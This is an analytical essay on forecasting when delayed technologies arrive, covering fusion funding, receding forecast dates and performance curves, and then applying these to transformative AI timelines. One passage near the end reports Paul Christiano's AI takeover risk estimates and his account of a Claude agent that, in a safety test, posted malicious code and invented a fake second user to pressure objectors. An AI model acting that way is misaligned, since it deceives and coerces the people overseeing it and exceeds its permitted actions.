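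Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he is not a neutral witness. The budget figures support his account of the funding, but they cannot show that the plan would have worked. Even the plan's pessimistic version, which assumed the physics would go badly, delayed the power plant only from 1998 to 2005. Nobody spent the money the plan called for, so the plant's absence is weak evidence about whether money can overcome the technical barrier.

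Private investors arrived much later. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) puts private funding at $14.24 billion over six years, about a fifth of the inflation-adjusted cost of the 1976 plan. Almost a third of it came in the latest year. As with household robots, some of this money followed technical progress. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised $1.8 billion after its new superconducting magnet worked in 2021. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company's $1 billion round is the industry's largest since then.

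Commonwealth Fusion Systems' test machine, SPARC, was about 80 percent complete in August 2026, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). It is meant to get more energy from fusion than it takes to keep the reaction going. Only the National Ignition Facility in California has done this, as the company's own writer acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). That facility fires lasers at a pellet of fuel, and the usual energy accounting leaves out most of the electricity the lasers use.

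*Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) describes fusion as "still unproven at commercial scale". The fusion company Helion says it will supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (TechSpot, 2026). In the industry association's survey of 56 companies, 71 percent expected a fusion plant to supply the grid by the 2030s. The companies have an obvious interest in that answer, but they also named unsolved problems, including how to make materials that survive the radiation and how reactors can produce enough of their own fuel.

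### Testing seven signs

Warning signs are easy to find once we know that an effort failed. A fairer test is to choose a year for each case when the outcome was still open, and consider only the signs people could have seen by then. Suitable years are 1966 for machine translation, 2012 for Alzheimer's drugs and fuel from straw, 2015 for laundry robots, 2017 for driverless cars, and early 2025 for software and mathematics.

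Suppose a capability counts as having arrived if, within ten years, it did the job without a person standing by to help. Software and mathematics pass, and so do driverless taxis, though only in some places. The other four cases were late. Alzheimer's drugs only just count as late, because lecanemab won approval in 2023. Reliable facts and learning on the job are still undecided, so they are not in the table.

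| Sign | Late cases that showed it | Late cases that did not | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted date keeps receding | Translation, laundry, straw fuel | Alzheimer's | None |
| No steady improvement in the quantity that matters | All four | None | None |
| Success is slow or costly to check | All four | None | Driverless cars |
| Value depends on very rare failures | None | All four | Driverless cars |
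| Nobody understands the underlying mechanism | Translation, Alzheimer's | Laundry, straw fuel | Software and mathematics |
| People redefine success | Translation | Laundry, Alzheimer's, straw fuel | Driverless cars |
| Demonstrations do not become products | All four | None | Driverless cars |

A lack of steady improvement has a perfect score, but this is weak evidence with only six cases. If a sign appeared in four of the six at random, it would pick out exactly the four late ones one time in 15. With seven unrelated signs of this kind, the chance that at least one would get a perfect score is

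1 − (14/15)⁷ ≈ 38 percent

The test is also biased, because people chose the signs after they knew how the cases ended, and several entries are matters of judgement. The results also depend on what counts as arrival. If arrival required wide use, driverless cars would count as late, and their four false alarms would become correct warnings. That would leave only one arrival to test for false alarms.

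How far ahead a forecast looks matters even more, because the signs are better evidence that a capability will not arrive soon than that it will never arrive. In 1966 machine translation showed six of the seven signs, all except dependence on rare failures, but it came into wide use forty years later.

### When the date keeps moving

Japan's surveys asked experts several times when medicine would be able to prevent metastasis, the spread of cancer to other parts of the body. Yokoo collects their answers. Some surveys have two predicted dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science.

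| Survey | Predicted date | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2009 | 2023 | 14 |

Over 32 years the predicted date moved 30 years later, so the expected wait shortened by only about three weeks per year. The pattern was already visible by 1987, when ten years had passed and the date had moved by 9 to 12 years. The 2023 date has also passed. In 2018 US regulators approved apalutamide, which delays metastasis in some men with prostate cancer, but no drug prevents metastasis in general. Respondents to the 2009 survey did not expect preventive drugs to be in general clinical use until 2032.

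Yokoo chose metastasis as an example of a topic that had not arrived, so it cannot show how reliable a receding forecast date is as a sign. The same surveys contain false alarms. The forecast date for a nationwide emergency medical service in Japan moved from 1986 to 1990 and then to 1997, but by 2009 the country had most of what the surveys had described. The date for large, efficient thin-film solar cells also receded, from 1998 to 2004 and then to 2019, but buyers got cheap solar power anyway.

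A predicted date can also slip because nobody did the work. The 1976 plan scheduled a fusion demonstration plant for 1998, but by 1990 a government panel was recommending a target of 2025. Much of that delay followed from the budget cuts, so it is weaker evidence of fusion's difficulty than the metastasis dates are of cancer's. A forecaster should check whether the work continued while the date slipped.

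In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023), Takeda, Keeley and Managi tested the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They took 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 and fitted a curve to the estimates of when a fusion plant would first supply electricity. The curve put fusion 19.3 years away in the early 1990s, 28.3 a decade later, 27.8 a decade after that, and 17.8 in 2022. They concluded that the joke was wrong and that progress was accelerating.

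The expected dates, calculated by adding those waits to the years of the estimates, are less encouraging. They moved from about 2011 to 2030 and then to 2040, where they stayed for the last ten years. It is still good news that they have stopped moving. But only one of the first-electricity estimates dates from before 2000, so the early part of the curve is close to guesswork. Takeda and his colleagues also admit that their search was not systematic, and they counted repetitions of the joke itself as estimates.

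### Steady improvement and performance curves

When engineers can measure progress towards a capability, they can plot it and extend the line. Economists have studied such performance curves mostly for costs. One version, named after Moore's law, assumes a product's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another, Wright's law, assumes it falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. For solar panels, the figures are about 11 percent a year and 23 percent per doubling.

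Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 products, including transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals. For every past year they could, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and compared the forecast with what happened next. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though its forecasts used the true figures for future production. Production of most products grows at a fairly steady rate, so the two laws give nearly the same forecasts.

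These forecasts come with a known margin of error. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly surprise, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future surprises, and the other from having misjudged the trend. For solar panels *K* is 0.153, so a ten-year forecast based on five past changes has a typical error of

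0.153 × √(10 + 100/5) ≈ 0.84

which means a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. The trend implies that panels will cost 30 percent of today's price in ten years, and about two times in three the true figure should be between 13 and 69 percent. For a one-year forecast the typical error is only about 18 percent. The actual errors across the 51 products were roughly as large as a fuller version of the model predicts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had already found that errors for many technologies follow the same distribution once they allow for differences in volatility and in how far ahead each forecast looks.

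This is a much better record than experts have for predicting when inventions will arrive, but it comes from products that already existed. Lafond and colleagues took their data from published studies of falling costs and kept only technologies that had clearly improved, so ethanol from straw could hardly have been included. A performance curve can therefore help predict when a working product will become affordable, but not when someone will first get a product to work.

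Wright's law also suggests that demand can speed up progress, because producers gain experience as they fill more orders, and costs fall. But cheaper products sell better, so the link between production and cost does not prove that orders cause the improvement. The benefit also varies widely between technologies. In the same data, production grew by about 40 percent a year for wind turbines and about 37 percent for solar panels, but costs fell by only 4 percent a year for turbines and about 11 percent for solar panels.

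Steady improvement in a measure helps a forecaster only if buyers care about that measure and someone knows how good it has to get. In 1995, reviewers of fusion research celebrated a 100-millionfold rise in fusion power over 20 years, according to the American Institute of Physics. They thought ignition, the point at which the reaction heats itself, needed only a modest further advance. They still did not expect commercial plants until about 2040, because a power plant also has to run for years and sell electricity at a competitive price.

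Among the seven cases, software had the most useful measure of progress. METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models could complete were rising steadily before coding agents came into wide use, and customers wanted models to complete longer tasks. In 2012, Alzheimer's researchers could measure amyloid falling, but no drug had slowed the decline that mattered to patients. No accepted test yet measures how well a language model learns a job over six months, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for that capability.

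An important weakness of this sign is that a flat curve can come just before an advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that even ordinary electronic components improve mostly in jumps. Nothing in the record of translation systems up to 1966 pointed to IBM's later statistical methods.

### Slow checks and missing theory

Checking was slow or costly in all four late cases, if that means developers could not test thousands of attempts a day without human help. Such testing was possible only in software and mathematics. The sign was a false alarm for driverless cars, because Waymo could start a limited service long before it had driven enough miles to prove that its cars caused fewer deaths. Slow checking delays proof of success, but companies can sometimes sell a product without complete proof, although makers of medicines usually can't.

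The lack of a theory is a less reliable sign, and is probably a serious warning only when checking results is also slow. ALPAC expected machine translation to need a deeper science of language, but the systems that succeeded learned from examples. Nobody can fully explain how a language model finds a proof, either. In both fields, developers could try many versions and keep what worked. The lack of a theory did more harm in Alzheimer's research, where each attempt took years and companies had to choose a target before they knew what caused the damage.

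### Rare failures, stalled demonstrations and redefined success

Dependence on rare failures did not identify any of the late cases. The early translation systems, the folding machines and the straw plants failed too often for their developers to worry about rare mistakes. The sign does help explain why a working product can take so long to spread. In 2017, it would have been a good reason to doubt that driverless taxis would be everywhere in 2026, but not that they would exist.

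A long gap between demonstration and product was visible in every late case, if successfully treating mice counts as a demonstration for Alzheimer's drugs. It was also visible for driverless cars, which crossed a desert in 2005 and still had no commercial service in 2017. A few years without a product is normal. The gap is a stronger warning sign when later results look no better than the first demonstration, as with machine translation by 1964.

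People usually redefine success too late for the change to serve as an early warning. By 1966 supporters of machine translation were counting output that human editors had to correct. But American regulators did not count landfill gas as cellulosic fuel until 2014, or approve an Alzheimer's drug because it removed plaques until 2021, when both fields were already in trouble. The sign can also be misleading when only one company changes the definition. Tesla was selling "Full Self-Driving" that needed an attentive driver while Waymo was preparing a driverless service.

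Redefining the target after a forecast is made distorts scoring the most, as happened with landfill gas, so a forecast should state in advance what would not count as meeting the target.

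## What demand says about when transformative AI arrives

Fusion researchers never received most of the money in their 1976 plan, but AI developers have no such shortage. Forecasts that transformative AI will arrive early rely on this funding. Customers and investors pay for computing power and researchers, which have so far brought steady gains in what AI can do. If present methods lack something, forecasters expect researchers to find it in time. There is good evidence for the spending and the gains, but forecasters who expect researchers to find whatever is missing are again inferring from demand that a capability will arrive.

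### What the money has bought

In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, the careers charity 80,000 Hours makes a detailed case for an early date. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. This definition leaves out physical work, so it is a lower bar than transformative AI.

By its estimate, the leading AI companies' revenue is running at about $100 billion a year. Revenue tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at 5.5-fold a year by September 2026. The computing power that developers use to train a model has grown more than fourfold a year, and better methods make each unit go about three times as far every year. Together these give

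4 × 3 = 12

times as much "effective compute" each year. Tenfold increases in training compute have brought fairly steady gains on many different tests.

METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. By its estimates, that length doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By September 2026, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks of more than 16 hours and 80 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours. A month of work is about 167 hours, or nearly six doublings from three hours, so if the trend continues, models would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time in the second half of 2028.

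80,000 Hours also extrapolates revenue. If AI revenue tripled every year, it would grow from $100 billion to $10 trillion in a little over four years, and the article suggests that systems earning that much would be close to AGI. Revenue is better evidence than potential value because customers have already paid for something that works. But they would be unlikely to spend $10 trillion a year on AI that could not do most office work. The trend can continue that far only if AI gains those capabilities, so it cannot be the reason to expect them.

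The money will also buy less after about 2028. AI already uses around half of the most advanced chip production, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print those chips. If ASML's output limits growth in chip production to 20 percent a year from 2029, and chips improve by 30 percent a year, computing power will grow by only 56 percent a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56) instead of tripling or more. Trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for more factories, but factories take years to build. The article therefore predicts that either AI will start overcoming these limits itself between about 2028 and 2032, or its progress will slow. Its very rough probabilities are 40 percent for transformative effects within a few years, 30 percent for a later arrival before 2036, and 30 percent for everything else.

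### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

The most pessimistic of the detailed forecasts is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), by a biologist who works on AI and an engineer at OpenAI. They count AI as transformative only if it does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and is in use on a large scale. They list ten things that have to happen by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The table combines the last five, which are that progress isn't derailed by regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics or economic depression.

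| Step | Their estimate | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | Models prove major theorems but still struggle with long, messy jobs |
| Make AI learn faster than people do | 40% | Achieved where a computer can check the results |
| Run it for under $25 an hour | 16% | A few dollars an hour for agents doing mathematics |
| Build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Robots still fail at most household tasks |
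| Make enough chips and power | 46% | Fast growth, with limits likely around 2030 |
| Avoid all five kinds of derailment | 38% | None has stopped AI so far |

Multiplying the ten estimates gives 0.4 percent.

The cost estimate has aged worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that human-level AI would need roughly as much computing as a brain, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. At 2023 prices that would cost about $1 million an hour. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours and several million dollars of computing. If the bill was $5 million, each agent cost

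5,000,000 / (10,000 × 88) ≈ $5.70 an hour

An agent that does mathematics lacks some of the abilities needed to do nearly all work, and those abilities may be more expensive. Still, a system good enough to solve a famous problem ran for less than a hundred-thousandth of the paper's expected cost for human-level AI.

They also supported their 60 percent for algorithms with examples of tasks that AI had failed to master, including driving and reading medical scans. They took investors' retreat from driverless cars as a bad sign because investors had seen evidence from inside the companies. Waymo has since expanded a great deal, but they had written that commercial success for driverless cars this decade would not surprise them.

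Raising the first three estimates to 80, 60 and 60 percent, and the chips and power estimate to 70 percent, increases the combined probability to about 4.6 percent. That is more than ten times the original result, but still far below the forecasts of people who expect AGI by 2030. Much of the remaining gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of so many steps.

Multiplication is correct if every estimate really takes account of the successes before it, which is hard to do. Imagine five steps and two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is an easy problem and every step has a 90 percent chance. In the other it is hard, and every step has a 10 percent chance. Each step looks like 50 percent when considered alone, and multiplying five of those gives 3 percent. The true answer is

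0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 percent

because one success is already strong evidence that the problem is easy. After it, the next step has an 82 percent chance, not 50.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know about this mistake and say they avoided it. For instance, they assumed that a world on its way to transformative AI would build chip factories much faster than today's. Their 16 percent for cost seems harder to defend. Researchers can only develop an algorithm if they can afford to run it many times, so a world that has found the algorithms is probably one where they are fairly cheap to run. Cheap algorithms also need fewer chips, which makes the manufacturing step easier. Other dependencies between the steps lower the probability, though, since they expect governments to be more likely to regulate or go to war when transformative AI looks close.

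### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil co-wrote the essay with Barnett that calls full automation inevitable, but he does not expect it soon. In a 2025 essay that 80,000 Hours considers probably the most influential case against near-term AGI, he gave a 50 percent chance that AI would automate all remote work within about 20 years and about a 30 percent chance within ten.

Erdil began with revenue too. He estimated the world's wages for work that people can do remotely at about $20 trillion a year. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expected the growth to slow before then, as it did in the internet industry. Internet companies' revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, and then its growth rate fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

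His other main argument concerns computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in tasks where AI has to act over many steps. He thinks evolution made brains efficient at the things people find easy, so the last jobs to automate will need the most computing power. He estimated that affordable computing power would clearly exceed that of all human brains in about 20 years.

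AI companies' revenue has grown faster since Erdil wrote, which counts against an early slowdown, but 18 months is a short test when the internet boom lasted ten years. The computing argument depends on how many operations a brain performs each second, which is very uncertain. Two of the best-known arguments for late dates rely on this number, but Erdil assumed 10¹⁵ and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed at least 100,000 times as many.

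### A forecast that got the spending right

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast known as Biological Anchors. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly developers would acquire it. Her central dates were in the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the middle date to 2043.

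Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes John Crox's later check of Cotra's and Davidson's models. Both were nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. But they expected better algorithms to make computing go 30 percent further each year, and the actual gain was about 200 percent. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. With the new figures, Davidson's model gives an arrival date of 2030.

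That error shifts the projected arrival of AGI by about ten years. Alexander says AGI in these models requires about a trillionfold increase in effective compute. Starting in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would achieve that by about 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year by about 2032.

Cotra largely foresaw the demand for AI and still missed by around twenty years, if the current forecasts are right. She anticipated how much money would come but misjudged how productive the research would be, which Acemoglu and Linn call δ, the number of advances that a dollar of research produces. The mistake made her forecast too late, whereas executives promised driverless cars too early.

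The corrected date of 2030 is not independent evidence that AGI will arrive then. Nobody has checked the estimate of how much computing AGI needs, since nobody has built AGI. The model also assumes that enough effective compute will produce AGI, which people who think AI needs a new method deny.

### If present methods are not enough

80,000 Hours answers that worry with an example from 2024, when gains from larger models seemed to be running out and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers took over. It claims that something similar has happened every year or two, and that while computing power and talent keep growing, "we should expect researchers to keep finding new drivers". This history is encouraging because it follows a single field continuously rather than picking out famous successes. But it starts with the deep learning boom, so it leaves out the decades when AI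 research often stalled. The improvements since the boom began may also have been easier to find than a way for a model to learn a job over months.

Alexander's argument about new paradigms, based on Lindy's Law, is more modest. On Astral Codex Ten, he also considers the objection that the easy ideas are found first. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI's workforce has grown exceptionally fast. He also says that laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while the current one still turns computing into results. If so, demand may delay the search for a missing method by directing money to methods that already work.

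Over ten years, his rule gives a 53 percent chance of an advance as big as the transformer and a 38 percent chance of one as big as deep learning. These chances are much higher than those from Davidson's rule for a field's central goal. But they cover any advance of that size. A forecaster needs the chance that the advance supplies what was missing, which must be lower.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings, expects very powerful AI sooner than almost anyone else here. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), by "takeover" he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run events on Earth and people could not stop them. He worries that developers reward models for scoring well rather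 than for helping. He described a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test and invented a second user to put pressure on the people who objected.

Christiano later put the risk of AI takeover at about 10 percent over the next year and gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence in that time unless the industry slows down (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his three-year estimate of near 50 percent assumes AI companies take no proactive steps. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

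These are not forecasts of transformative AI, although a takeover requires AI capable of one. A few very expensive systems might take over without being able to do most jobs as cheaply as humans. Constantin says he changed his view partly because of the hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a month. Those results are better evidence of what AI will be able to do than its potential value is, but they are less informative about work that a computer cannot check.

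The forecasts also cover different outcomes, which explains some of the spread in their dates. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate comes from a conversation with Patel.

| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One chance in three within a year, unless the industry slows |
| Davidson's model, corrected | AGI | 2030 |
| Greenblatt | AI better than every person at any job | Even odds by about 2033 |
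| 80,000 Hours | AI better than people at almost all cognitive tasks | More than 50% by 2035 |
| Erdil | Automation of all remote work | Even odds by about 2045 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Nearly all work for under $25 an hour, on a large scale | 0.4% by 2043 |

### When AI does the research

AI can help to improve AI, whereas a plant that makes ethanol from straw or a robot that does laundry cannot design a better version of itself. Many forecasters therefore think that the record of other technologies is a poor guide. Money from strong demand normally pays for human researchers, who take decades to raise and train, but AI companies could spend it on running more copies of a model to do the research.

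This has started to happen. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, a skill many people had expected to remain human for longer. On eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew conclusions from the results. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

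Greenblatt told Patel that he expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and probably to beat people at every job within a year after that. 80,000 Hours suggests that the feedback loop from automating AI research could compress three to five years of progress into less than one.

Anthropic's figure implies much less than that so far. Its own models supplied the ratings behind it. Even if Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and without supervision, and people had done the rest at their usual speed, the whole would have gone only

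1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. A tenfold increase in speed would require AI to take over at least 90 percent of the work. At the rate of change since February that might not take long, but the remaining tasks are probably the ones that AI does worst.

Erdil objects that research also needs chips for experiments. If more AI researchers shared the same chips, they would soon be waiting for results. He adds that many important improvements only show up in very large models, so small experiments would miss them. In 2025 he gave about a 10 percent chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold at some point in the next decade without a large increase in computing power. *TasteVal* weakens this objection, because a researcher who needs less than half the computing for a result can do more with the same chips. But it covers eight tasks, and its results may not carry over to the largest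 experiments.

Waiting time is harder to avoid. If the missing method would let a model learn a job over six months, the obvious test takes six months, however many AI researchers are available. They could look for a short test that predicts the result of the long one. Alzheimer's researchers hoped falling amyloid would be such a test, but it repeatedly proved misleading.

AI research therefore sets this case apart from the others, and is probably the best reason to expect demand to have more effect here. Such research will help most if the missing method can be found through many quick experiments.

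### A worked calculation

The disagreement becomes clearer if we separate what money can buy from what it cannot. For a forecast of whether transformative AI will exist as a working product within ten years, let

P = g × [s + (1 − s) × r]

Here g is the chance that computing power and research keep growing. If they do, s is the chance that present methods are enough. If present methods are not enough, r is the chance that somebody finds the missing method and turns it into a product in time. The numbers below are illustrative.

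An optimist might choose 0.9 for g, 0.5 for s and 0.3 for r:

0.9 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3] = 0.585

A sceptic who agrees about growth might choose 0.2 for s and 0.1 for r:

0.9 × [0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1] = 0.252

The formula is slightly too strict, because it implies that success is impossible if growth stops. But statistical translation came after most of the American funding had ended.

Demand has its clearest effect on g, but g is already high in both forecasts. If growth were certain, the optimist's answer would rise only to 0.65 and the sceptic's to 0.28. A larger change in g is possible downward, since a financial crash, a war over Taiwan or a deliberate slowdown could each stop the growth. Christiano, for example, wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. Using Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's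 38 percent chance of avoiding derailment as g would cut the optimist's answer to about 0.25.

Demand cannot change s, because present methods are either sufficient or not, and more money only helps us find out sooner. Yet s accounts for most of the difference between the two forecasts. The sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.252 to 0.495 if only s were changed to the optimist's value, and to 0.396 if only r were.

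How far demand can move r is much less certain. Suppose the market for the missing method were ten times as large as the sceptic had assumed, and AI research responded to market size as drug research does. At Dubois and colleagues' elasticity of 0.23, r would rise from 0.10 to 0.16, and the final answer to 0.30. At an elasticity of 1, both r and the final answer would rise to 0.65. The same increase in demand could leave the sceptic's forecast almost unchanged or make it more optimistic than the optimist's. AI that does research might push the elasticity towards 1, but nobody has measured it.

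### Warning signs for each term

The signs that accompanied delays in other fields are mostly favorable for s, at least for work that a computer can check. Effective compute and METR's task lengths have both risen steadily, and coding agents soon became products. According to 80,000 Hours, every group of experts it reviewed has also moved its predicted dates much closer in the last few years. Its author predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but models had nearly completed it by September.

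Rare failures are the main evidence against transformative AI arriving soon. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate and succeeds 80 percent of the time on three-hour tasks, it will succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. Many employers need that reliability on much longer tasks. As with driverless cars, these failures may for years limit where people use AI without preventing useful products.

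Another problem is that the forecasts in the table define success differently. A forecaster who gives a high value for s when thinking about office work should use a lower value for AI that also does physical work, because robots fail at most household tasks.

The evidence is less favourable for r. There is still no trend to extrapolate for learning on the job, checking a proposed method could take months, and researchers disagree about what is missing. These are reasons to keep r low over ten years, but not near zero, because machine translation looked much the same in 1966, and speech recognition supplied a better method long afterwards. Far more people work on problems related to AI than worked on problems related to translation, which makes it more likely that a method will arrive this way but doesn't help predict when.
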